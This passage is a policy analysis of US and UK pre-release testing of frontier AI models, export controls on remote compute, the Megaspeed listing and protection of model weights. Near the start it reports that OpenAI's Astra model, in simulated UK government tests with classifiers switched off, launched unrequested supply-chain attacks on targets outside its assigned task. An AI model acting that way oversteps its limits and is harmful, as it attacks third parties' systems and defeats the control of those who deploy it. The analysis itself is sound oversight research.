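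That left 27 days between the public warning and the start of release. To give the government the full 30 days before September 3, OpenAI would have had to deliver Astra by August 4, the day White House staff explained the finished framework to companies. It may well have done so earlier under its agreement with CAISI, but the new procedure is very unlikely to have had much effect on that test.

UK AISI tested Astra before release, as its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in a September letter, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The institute published its main result on September 28, and The Next Web described it in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). Testers ran the model in a fully simulated environment with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off.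 In 29.2 percent of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which means breaking into a target by tampering with software the target relies on. Nobody had asked for the attack, and the targets were outside its assigned task. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did the same in 6.3 percent of runs.

In these runs Astra broke into systems without being asked, more than four times as often as the earlier model, so the result is evidence about its conduct as well as its skill. A developer's forecast before training would probably miss this kind of behavior, which is a good reason to test the finished model even when officials have known about the run for months. The percentages do not predict how often the public product would behave this way, since the classifiers were off and the environment was simulated.

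It is harder to tell what the finding changed. The version that OpenAI released to the public refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group. These are the kind of precautions one would hope to see after a worrying test, but OpenAI had raised the alarm itself on August 7 and might have taken them without any outside testing. The public learned of the British result 25 days after the release began, though OpenAI presumably knew sooner.

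Much less is public about American testing. Mint, citing Politico, quoted a senior official as saying that reviewing American models before partners receive them had been policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". That implies that US agencies examined Astra too, but there appears to be no published American account of what they tested or found, or of whether the NSA director designated Astra a covered frontier model. The lack of an account is unsurprising given the instruction to CAISI in June, and it doesn't mean that the testing was poor. As a result, the best public evidence about how a leading American model behaved before release came from a foreign government.

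### Whether American testers go first

The UK government nearly lost its access in September, when the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. Politico broke the story, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic did not give UK AISI Claude Mythos 5.1, which it said was available only to a set of US organisations. De Zoete acknowledged the gap in his letter but wrote that the institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models.

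The administration's reason was that it wanted to secure American systems before the models went to partners. If a model can find unknown flaws in software that federal agencies run, each additional organisation that has it before the agencies fix those flaws adds some risk. The added risk from UK AISI is probably small, though, because it is an experienced government tester from a close ally, and the delay could do more harm. If US agencies take the full 30 days and the developer releases the model on day 30, a British team that has to wait for them gets no time to test it before release. To give that team two weeks, the developer would have to hold the finished model until day 44. If the two teams worked at the same time, both would finish by day 30, and either might catch what the other missed.

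By October 11 the administration had dropped the request, according to a *Telegraph* report cited by Reuters in The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), also citing the *Telegraph*, reports that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied privately, and that the restored access covers unreleased models from Google DeepMind as well as OpenAI and Anthropic.

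The rule remained unclear after the reversal. Under the executive order, the US government gets access before "other trusted partners". If UK AISI counts as a trusted partner, the order seems to give it access only after the US government. If it doesn't, its access depends on the unpublished framework. In August Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner, and in October Conner was still asking about sharing with foreign governments.

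The episode showed Britain that a testing institute with a large budget and good relations can lose access because another country's government makes a request to a private company. UK AISI has no legal right to obtain a model, and such a right would have helped. Narayan planned to tighten the law on reporting AI-related security breaches, but as Butcher describes it, that duty would fall on operators of critical infrastructure, and it would not give the institute a right to test models.

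### Whether the tests bind anyone

Under these arrangements, an evaluator who finds something alarming can tell the developer and other officials but can't hold back the release. Khan makes this objection to OpenAI's June plan, which would make testing by CAISI compulsory but would not let CAISI block a model that did badly. The objection applies more strongly to the executive order, under which even the test is optional. Khan contrasts OpenAI's plan with one modelled on aviation safety that Anthropic published eight days later. Anthropic's plan would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that fails.

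Several critics think the government has more power over releases than the order suggests. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the voluntary programme was really a system of involuntary preapproval, and cites the restrictions the government placed on an Anthropic model and sought for an OpenAI model in June. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) makes the same case from the other side of politics. Conner wrote it, so it isn't independent of his later article. He argues that because the rules are secret, a president could favour one company or punish another without outsiders knowing.

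The complaints that testers are powerless and that the government licenses models in secret can both be right. Testers have no formal power to stop a release, but a company that has seen the government act against a competitor may treat a request as an order. The effect of a bad test result then depends on how much the company fears the administration and whether senior officials care about the result. This is a poor basis for a safety system, because a developer's standing with the administration could decide whether its model is released or delayed, regardless of how dangerous the model is.

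The order is slightly ambiguous about whether the NSA director's "determination" means setting the threshold or judging a particular model against it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it as both, and objects that no outside expert could then catch a mistake. Many regulators both write and apply standards, but they usually publish them and companies can challenge their decisions, whereas this standard is classified. The NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so it has its own uses for a model that is good at hacking and might judge the risks of a release differently from an agency that only defends networks.

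The Federation proposes bringing in federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. These centers have secure facilities and experience with the agencies involved, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. Cleared federal officials would still make the final decision. The Federation admits that the extra step takes time, which matters when the whole period is at most 30 days. The Pentagon, which includes the NSA, would designate the centers and already has contracts with them. They would therefore be a good check on technical errors and pressure from developers, but a weaker one on the NSA's own interests. The Federation's other proposal, that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, avoids this problem and would cost very little.

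An analysis in Just Security makes a legal case for voluntary testing, arguing that a compulsory scheme would quickly fail in court without a statute behind it. The order invokes no such statute. On that view, the administration could either have a voluntary programme in June or wait for Congress to pass a statute.

Voluntary testing also lets the government develop benchmarks that a compulsory system would need. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that a government benchmark able to show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold is a sturdier foundation than President Biden's 2023 order provided. Khan's analysis partly supports this, finding that the field still has no agreed way to measure several of the gravest risks, including loss of control over a model. Until tests for these risks exist, a law requiring developers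 to pass them would not achieve much. Cooperation has also given the government access that is hard to specify in a statute, such as access to models without safeguards and to engineers willing to explain them.

These are good reasons to start with voluntary tests but weaker reasons to rely on them for long, because voluntary testing works worst with the developer that has most to hide. The government's position seems to be changing. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, said in October that officials would not simply wait for companies to report that they had done their work, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. The Force was considering how the government could check safety claims for itself, perhaps through outside auditors whose findings officials could verify. Under the White House accord, companies aim to have an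 external auditor monitoring model safety by December 31, 2026, as CNA reported, though that commitment is also voluntary.

The American AI Security Act, a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, would make testing compulsory. Developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before first release and again after substantial modifications, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the NSA would look for biological, chemical, radiological and cyber threats. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more, and a developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deployment. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy the model.

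The bill would remove the developer's right to refuse a test and would give the findings some force. The NSA's workload would also matter more, because a model that arrived unannounced in a busy month could be released untested after at most 60 days. Early notice would help the NSA prepare, but the bill's duty begins before a model's release, not before its training, so the NSA might first hear of a model on the day the 60-day period starts.

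## Reviewing foreign customers and espionage risks

Officials can start investigating the customer on the day a report arrives because they need only a name at first, whereas testers have to wait for a model. They may not learn much from the name. If a US cloud company reports that a firm registered in Singapore has booked a large cluster, the firm could be an ordinary start-up, a subsidiary of a Chinese technology group, or a shell set up by someone who couldn't obtain the computing openly.

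### From a name to a decision

Officials would first try to find out who owns the firm and who will use the model. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) suggests asking who the contractual customer is, who ultimately benefits from the computing, where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, and whether an intermediary is training a model for somebody else. The cloud company knows who signed the contract and who pays, but for the rest it largely depends on what the customer tells it. Company registers help only if they record the real owners. The American one mostly doesn't, because in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners. A Chinese group that rents through a Delaware subsidiary therefore need not appear in the register.

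Officials would then check the names against government lists, and the consequences would depend on which list produced a match. Americans may not do business with anyone on the Treasury's main sanctions list, or with any company in which sanctioned parties together own at least half, so a cloud provider has to stop serving such a customer. The Entity List, which BIS maintains, restricts exports. An American company needs a license to send goods, software or technology to a listed firm, but BIS has traditionally treated renting out computing power as a service, which those controls don't cover. A cloud company may therefore be legally free to keep serving a customer on the Entity List. BIS still advises caution because it regards any transaction with a listed firm as a red flag, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*.

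If the lists show nothing, intelligence agencies may still have information from intercepted messages or allied governments. They may be reluctant to let other officials rely on it, because the company could work out how the agencies got it. Officials' next steps depend on how much they can prove.

| Response | Who decides | What the government has to show | Effect on a training run |
|---|---|---|---|
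| Sanctions | Treasury | A link to a country, group or activity that a sanctions programme covers | Americans must stop serving the customer |
| License refusal | BIS, with other departments | That the transaction needs a license and carries too much risk | The supplier or data center cannot lawfully go ahead |
| Entity listing | A committee of departments, which Commerce chairs | Reasonable cause to believe the company poses a significant risk to national security or foreign policy | The company gets no new American hardware, but may be able to keep renting |
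| Prosecution | Justice Department | A crime, beyond reasonable doubt | Usually none, because the run is over by then |

### The proposal to verify foreign customers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have addressed the Singapore firm's case directly. American companies that rent out computing power would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers and of the owners behind them, and make their foreign resellers do the same. They would also have had to report any foreign customer's transaction that could result in the training of a large AI model that could be used in cyberattacks. President Biden's 2023 order set the initial threshold for such models at 10^26 operations.

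The provider would have had 15 days to report after the transaction, or after learning what the transaction was for. The report would have covered the customer's identity and means of payment, the run's expected start and end dates, the estimated compute, and the customer's measures to protect the model weights. If a customer signed a contract on May 1 for a run starting on June 1, Commerce would have received the report by May 16. This is much faster than the quarterly filings that BIS proposed for developers later that year, and it would have provided the independent check that those filings lacked. The proposal would also have let the Secretary of Commerce act on the reports by forbidding or restricting accounts for particular foreign customers or countries.

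Its weak point was that the duty to report depended on whether a model could be used in cyberattacks, which a provider can't judge from its usage records.

Commerce took comments on its proposed rule until the end of April 2024 and appears never to have issued a final one. The duty to report training runs lost its legal basis when President Trump revoked Biden's order, but the duty to verify customers rests on an order Trump signed on January 19, 2021, at the end of his first term. Commerce could probably finalize the verification requirement without new legislation. For now the proposal is dormant, and an American cloud company that rents chips in Virginia to a foreign developer has no general duty to tell the government about the training run.

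### The remote-access rule

The government has done more about data centers abroad. Export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the best American chips, but did not clearly stop them from renting those chips in other countries. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, Senator Maria Cantwell's letter of November 15, 2026 cited reporting that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centers.

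On November 19, BIS published an interim final rule on remote access, which took effect the same day while BIS takes comments until January 19, 2027. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a license if they know that the chips are going to a data center abroad that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". These are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or any of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Under export law, "knowing" includes being aware of a high probability that this is the case.

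The unit multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 comes to 15,832. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that a customer crosses the threshold with 758 of them. Five racks of Nvidia's newer GB200 system are also enough.

The limit of 758 H100s is tiny by the standards of frontier training. At 16-bit precision, those chips have a combined peak of about 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second, and at 40 percent utilisation they would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The cluster threshold in the 2024 reporting draft, 10^20 operations per second, is about 133 times that peak. Any frontier run for a Chinese company in a foreign data center is therefore far over the limit, but so is much ordinary commercial work. BIS will have to pick out the few cases that matter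 from many license applications.

### One customer under the rule

Suppose a start-up registered in Singapore, whose ultimate parent is headquartered in Hangzhou, wants to rent 2,100 H100s from a data center in Osaka. The data center has to buy the chips first.

The supplier must ask the data center what checks it has made on its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns them. A Singapore registration isn't enough, because the rule depends on who the ultimate parent is. The chips amount to 33 million units, nearly three times the threshold, so the supplier needs a license. If the data center can't or won't answer, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use unless it resolves the doubt before shipping.

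The customer might try to stay under the limit by renting 700 chips at each of three sites. Each site would provide only 11 million units, but BIS adds together the totals of sites that share resources and workloads, even if only over a network. The customer might instead have an unrelated Singapore company rent the chips and train the model on its behalf. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the rule also requires a license for remote access used to train or supply models for the restricted companies.

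If the data center already has the chips and switches them from a Japanese customer to the start-up, the data center needs the license, even if it played no part in importing them. If it was serving the start-up before November 19, it has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions", according to the rule as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

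BIS considers applications case by case. A new service can't lawfully start until BIS approves it, so a slow answer delays the customer rather than the government. Officials don't have that leverage with voluntary testing. However, the application covers who will use the chips and doesn't have to describe the model, and the rule doesn't create a channel from BIS's licensing staff to CAISI's testers.

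If the data center were in Malaysia instead, and neither it nor the end user belonged to an American group, the supplier would need a license to send the chips there regardless of who rented them. The same goes for Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. American-headquartered recipients in these five countries are exempt, provided the supplier reports each month on the parties, the quantity of chips, their total performance and their destination, according to another National Law Review (2026) article. These reports would show BIS where large clusters are growing, but not what anyone trains on them.

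If the data center were in Texas, the remote-access rule would not apply, because nobody would have exported the chips. Commerce would have to rely on narrower rules, such as the ban on Americans knowingly supporting foreign military-intelligence work. So the US government now has stronger powers over a Chinese group's training run in Osaka than over the same run in Texas. This makes some sense, because American investigators can subpoena a data center in Texas or search it with a warrant. But they need a reason to investigate, which the dormant 2024 proposal was meant to provide.

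### Whether BIS may regulate a computing service

The legal difficulty is that BIS controls exports of items, and access to a distant computer is a service. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it power to control remote access. Congress has not passed the bill, and BIS's support for it makes it harder for BIS to argue that it already had that power.

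BIS regulates the chips to avoid openly regulating the service. This seems fairly safe legally when a supplier is about to ship new hardware, since export controls have always depended partly on what the recipient will do with the goods. The legal basis is much weaker for chips that have been in Osaka for two years. BIS calls a switch to a prohibited customer an "in-country transfer", although the chips stay in the same rack with the same owner, and a court might not accept that. WilmerHale also notes that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition the 90-day licenses would lift.

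BIS also says that part of the ban is not new. A rule from October 2023 restricted exports of chips "for" companies based in China, and BIS now reads this to cover data centers where such a company is the only remote user or the main one, using more than half the computing. On this reading, some data centers have been breaking the law for three years. Companies that relied on the earlier advice have a strong case that this is unfair, especially since BIS announced in 2025 that it would not enforce the Biden administration's wider set of chip rules.

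Most data centers will probably comply anyway, because they need American chips next year and can't wait for a court to decide. But BIS's claim about the past discourages them from reporting. BIS tells companies that broke the older rule to disclose this voluntarily. According to Mondaq's *BIS Promulgates Enforcement And Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policies* (2024), it can close such a case by taking no action, sending a warning, settling, bringing formal charges or referring it for prosecution. An operator that wants to tell the government about a worrying customer may therefore have to admit to serving that customer. But if a company deliberately decides not to disclose a significant violation, that counts against it later.

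It is also unclear how keen BIS is to enforce the rule. BIS (2026) stressed in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule.

### Megaspeed

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, shows how long the government can take to act on information it already has. Officials suspected that Megaspeed was diverting restricted Nvidia chips to China, which Megaspeed denies. Although nobody had reported a training run, the steps were much the same as those that would follow a report about a foreign customer. Megaspeed was also a large buyer, importing at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware through affiliates between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg, as cited by The Straits Times.

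Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) sets out a timeline that the Commerce and Justice departments published in November 2026. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring picked up suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The departments' statement gives no date for that step and announces no charges.

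BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List on November 23, 2026, 17 months after the site visit. The six included Megaspeed's parent, Malaysian and Thai subsidiaries, and a Singapore firm owned by Alibaba. Three consecutive training runs of 145 days each would have fit in those 17 months.

The government had the legal power to act sooner. To list a company, it needs evidence of a significant risk, but not proof of a crime. BIS had announced in May 2025 that it might list foreign companies for training AI models that could support Chinese weapons or military-intelligence work, even if the companies had not broken its rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Lays Groundwork For More 'High Probability'‑Based Enforcement* (2025). The government also had people to make inquiries, since BIS had sent agents to Singapore.

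A listing warns the suspect, who may then destroy records or move the chips, and this could justify a short delay. RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), a partisan source citing the *New York Times*, says that the Justice Department asked Commerce's agents to pause their work. The concern about warning the suspect is less convincing here because Megaspeed had known since the June 2025 visit that it was under suspicion.

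A general freeze on new listings seems a better explanation. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that before November 23, Commerce had last added a company to the list in October 2025. The United States and China agreed a trade truce around then, and officials may have held back new listings to protect it. If so, better evidence about Megaspeed would have made little difference.

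Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Commerce. According to RedState, he claimed that four agencies had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months but that Commerce had "the pen". The committee that decides on listings can add a company by majority vote, but Commerce chairs the committee and publishes the rule, so it can apparently delay a listing that other departments want.

The listing finally came about two weeks after news outlets reported an affair between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Alice Huang, who had left Megaspeed in August 2025. Officials suspected her of spying for China, an allegation the Chinese government called groundless. According to CNN, as cited by MeriTalk, US officials disagreed over the evidence that Chinese intelligence had recruited her, and Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators had reached no conclusion. The government could have listed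 the company without settling that question. The change in November seems to have been in the amount of public attention.

People still dispute what the listing covers. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, noted that it omits the usual footnote extending such bans to foreign-made goods that contain American technology. BIS replied that sending Megaspeed any advanced AI chip is now illegal, wherever the chip was made, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. Senator Pete Ricketts had proposed a bill that would force a listing decision within 30 days. Commerce could still decline to list a company under such a deadline, but it would be clear who had made that decision.

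### Protecting a domestic developer from spies

All of this concerns customers who may themselves be the threat. When a report is about an American developer, the worry is instead that a foreign government will try to steal the model. Licenses and listings do little to stop a spy on the developer's staff.

Under a 1981 executive order, the FBI leads counterintelligence (detecting and countering foreign spies) inside the United States. CAISI and BIS can pass on a concern but can't open a counterintelligence investigation. The NSA and CIA mainly collect intelligence abroad, where they might learn that a foreign service is interested in a particular developer. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center coordinates policy and warns industry but has no investigators. It is part of the Director of National Intelligence's office, so Jay Clayton oversees it as well as the Super Intelligence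 Force, but the FBI answers to the Attorney General.

The FBI needs more evidence for more intrusive methods. The Attorney General's guidelines of 2008 set out the levels:

- For an assessment, agents need only a proper purpose, such as protecting a likely target. They can search public and government records and interview people who agree to talk.
- For a preliminary investigation, they need information or an allegation that a threat to national security may exist.
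- For a full investigation, they need specific facts that reasonably indicate such a threat.
- To wiretap a suspected spy, they generally need a court order based on probable cause that the person is an agent of a foreign power.

A report that a developer will start a large run on June 1 would justify only an assessment, because training a model is not suspicious. But the early notice would give agents a reason to meet the developer's security staff in May, before the run has produced anything to steal. Agents could explain how foreign services recruit people and ask who will have access to the checkpoints. If the developer mentioned that an engineer had been copying files to a private account, agents could open an investigation.

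Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centers to a personal account for about a year from May 2022, while working with Chinese technology companies. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets in January 2026, more than two years after Google discovered the copying in late 2023. The conviction may deter others, but it could not get the files back, and the same would be true of stolen weights.

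Agents can also do harm by suspecting the wrong people. The developers employ many researchers born in China. The FBI's guidelines do not allow it to investigate someone solely because of their ethnicity or national origin. In 2022 the Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage, after several cases against academics collapsed and critics said it had created an appearance of bias. If officials responded to a report of a training run by screening every foreign-born employee, they would repeat that mistake and might drive away people the developer needs. Unless the developer does classified work, the government cannot require security clearances for its staff or order it to dismiss anyone.

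Another body, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, handles foreign owners and is chaired by the Treasury. It can review a foreign investor's purchase of control over an American developer, and some smaller stakes that bring access to sensitive technology or a board seat. The review can take 45 days and a further investigation another 45, after which the president can block the deal or order the investor to sell. The committee can only review transactions, so a training run would not by itself give it anything to review. But a report of the run might reveal that a foreign investor has a right to see technical results, which would be a good reason to examine an investment that nobody had notified. Britain is stricter about notification. Its National Security and Investment Act requires investors to notify the government before they take more than 25 percent of a company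 in any of 17 sensitive fields, including AI.

If the FBI learns that a foreign intelligence service is targeting a developer, it will usually want to warn the company. The warning may rest on classified information, and many developers have few people with clearances, so agents often have to leave out the details that would help engineers most. They might say that a foreign service is interested in the company's cluster without saying which supplier or employee it has approached.

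## Helping developers protect model weights

A vague warning is easier to use six months before a training run than in the middle of one. A developer that knows only that a foreign intelligence service is interested in its cluster can still decide where to keep checkpoints, who may copy them and how to monitor the network. These decisions are hard to change once the run has started. Helping developers protect weights probably gains more from early notice than any other response, because added security can't recover a checkpoint that has already been stolen, while a late test can still find a dangerous ability.

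*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the nonprofit research organisation RAND, lists training among the five settings in which developers have to protect weights. A thief could use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, and RAND estimated that running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

The defender's main advantage is the size of the weights. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, points out that frontier weights take up terabytes, so nobody can memorise them or pass them on in conversation. A thief could copy a two-terabyte checkpoint in under three minutes over a link of 100 gigabits per second. If hardware at the edge of the cluster limited outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, the same copy would take 185 days.

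A training cluster serves no customers, so it can tolerate a tight limit on outgoing data better than a released product can, unless it spans several sites that constantly exchange data. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. Engineers have to design the network around the limit, which is much easier before the run.

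### Five levels of security

RAND grades a developer's defences by the attackers they should withstand. Each security level (SL) includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
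| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | A restricted software interface to the weights, approval by several people for sensitive access |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for Top Secret material, eight independent layers |

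SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest remaining risks at that level. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, and thought reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. Its experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply on SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 was enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

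Developers don't publish their security levels. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, a co-lead of the SL5 Task Force estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. This is one informed person's guess, and developers may have improved since. The Task Force is writing a standard for SL5 with more than 50 participants from AI developers, data centers, chip suppliers and national security, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

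More recent work has improved the plans for SL5, but mainly for protecting models after training. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) sets out a design for purpose-built SL5 facilities that run trained models. A developer could put a finished model in one, but would still have to train it somewhere else. For the next run or two, a government visit can realistically help a developer reach SL3 and adopt parts of SL4. That would stop many thieves, but probably not a top-priority operation by a state such as China.

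### What agencies can offer

Government agencies know things about attackers that a private security team can't easily find out. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone et al., 2025) suggests that the NSA and CISA send specialists to carry out simulated attacks on a developer's systems, or to work alongside its defenders during them. Agencies could also help vet employees, as the government already does for transportation workers, and grant some of them security clearances. For staff without clearances, agencies can write "tearlines", which are short versions of secret reports that leave out the sources.

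An essay from the Institute for Progress (IFP) goes further, proposing that the government share techniques for protecting hardware against tampering, including some it has so far withheld. The government would also build small secure facilities that could take in a model in an emergency, if the developer discovered only after training that the model was critical to protect. Such facilities would be especially useful to a government that had received late notice, but none appear to exist yet.

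The administration has ordered much of this help. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on June 5, gave four officials until October 3 to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies". The four are the heads of the Pentagon and the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence, and the director of the NSA, who acts through the agency's AI Security Center. The center is part of the NSA's cybersecurity arm and in 2024 published advice on deploying AI systems securely.

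The partnerships may include:

- sharing intelligence about threats
- joint exercises in which specialists attack AI systems
- help with vetting personnel
- security research that companies can't undertake alone
- better physical and cyber security at data centers
- technical support like that for defense contractors.

In May, IAPS's *After Mythos* had recommended that the NSA's center extend its industry partnerships to frontier developers and the data centers that hold their weights, so the memorandum builds on work the NSA already does.

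The memorandum doesn't mention training runs, however, and doesn't require any agency to visit a developer when it hears of one. It also isn't addressed to the Commerce Department, where early notice is most likely to arrive, so someone there would still have to pass the news to the NSA. All of the memorandum's tasks depend on available funding, and it gives companies no enforceable right to receive help.

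Little is public about what the agencies have done since. In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency was talking to developers and wanted access to all the models, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*. He named no companies, and the talks he described were about testing and using models. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reported that in September the NSA, CISA and the FBI publicly warned that Chinese companies were using distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. The warning is useful, but it does little for a developer in the middle of a run, because distillation usually becomes a threat once outsiders can query a model.

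The agencies do not appear to have announced any partnership by the October deadline, though they may have good reasons to keep one secret. But on November 30, *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) still urged Washington to treat developers' security as a national responsibility instead of a private business decision.

### One run, two visits

Suppose a developer plans a 145-day run, from June 1 to October 23, on a rented cluster of the size given in BIS's 2024 draft. A report reaches the NSA's AI Security Center either on the previous December 1 or on August 12, halfway through the run. In both cases, the developer welcomes a visit within a week. The timings in the table are rough assumptions.

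| Measure | Visit in December | Visit in August |
|---|---|---|
| Threat briefing | Possible, and can shape the design | Possible |
| Fewer people with access to checkpoints | In place before the first checkpoint | Possible, but people may already have made copies |
| Simulated attack | In spring, with time for repairs | Small and cautious, to avoid stopping the run |
| Background checks on key staff | Mostly complete by June | Results may come after the run |
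| Hardware limits on outgoing traffic | Possible if the developer orders early | Too late for this run |
| Isolated storage for the final weights | Ready well before October | Possible if work starts at once |
| New SL5 building | Too late | Too late |

The December team would first ask the developer and the cloud company to list every system that will hold a checkpoint and agree who protects each one. The cloud company controls the building and the guards, while the developer controls its staff accounts, so each may assume the other is watching a particular server. The two companies could then cut the number of people with direct access to the checkpoints. Some of RAND's experts wanted this number in the low tens, though others thought this was neither necessary nor feasible.

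Six months is still too short for some measures. A Top Secret clearance often takes longer, so agencies might have to brief whichever employees already hold one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) says organisations should plan buildings, personnel security programs and supply-chain checks well in advance. The paper covers the methods behind a model, which are even harder to protect than its weights because a researcher can reveal them in conversation. But a developer needs the same buildings and checks to protect weights at the higher security levels. To have them in time, it would have to start before settling the details of the run.

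In August, the visitors would first have to look for intruders who are already inside, because state hacking groups often go undetected for years. They would also have less freedom to interrupt the work. A cluster of this size has about 100,000 H100-class chips, so at an assumed $2 per chip-hour, each day's pause would cost $4.8 million. A three-day pause for an urgent repair would add about 2 percent to the cost of the run. That seems worth paying to keep the model from a hostile government, but the developer might disagree, because it would still have its own copy after a theft.

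The late visit is still worth making. A thief who took the August checkpoint would have a working model but would need to do the other half of the training to match the developer's final one. The final weights won't exist until October, and the developer may then use them internally for weeks before release. The team could spend the rest of the run preparing a safer place to keep them.

### What gets in the way

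Developers may refuse this help, since the memorandum covers only willing companies. The largest seem unlikely to refuse outright, as *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, notes that AI companies have asked for easier dealings with national security agencies. A developer is more likely to accept a briefing but keep government testers away from its code. It might reasonably worry that a team from the NSA, which wants access to every model, would report back on more than security. A written agreement that the team will use what it learns only for protection would help.

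Developers also have less reason to spend on security than the public would like. According to IFP's essay, a company bears only part of the harm if somebody compromises its model, and a company that invests heavily in security on its own falls behind competitors that don't. If the developer refuses help, an agency can still approach the cloud company about securing the building and the network. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that the most common standards were not designed for AI training and do not define checkpoints and training runs as critical data, so a cloud company that meets them may believe it is more secure than it is.

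Agencies may not have enough people. IFP proposes quarterly exercises in which government hackers attack strategically important AI systems using the methods of a hostile state. Five developers would require 20 exercises a year. If each exercise occupies a team for six weeks, the government would need three full-time teams of people who have clearances, understand AI clusters and are willing to work for government pay. The memorandum orders a reserve of outside AI experts to support federal work. This might help, but recruits without clearances could not immediately join the most sensitive exercises.

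Tearlines don't always solve the problem of secrecy. Suppose intelligence officers learn that a foreign service has broken into a maker of cooling equipment. They could write a tearline telling the developer to disconnect that maker's remote-maintenance software. But if the developer is the only customer using the software, the warning might expose the source, and the officers may decide to say nothing.

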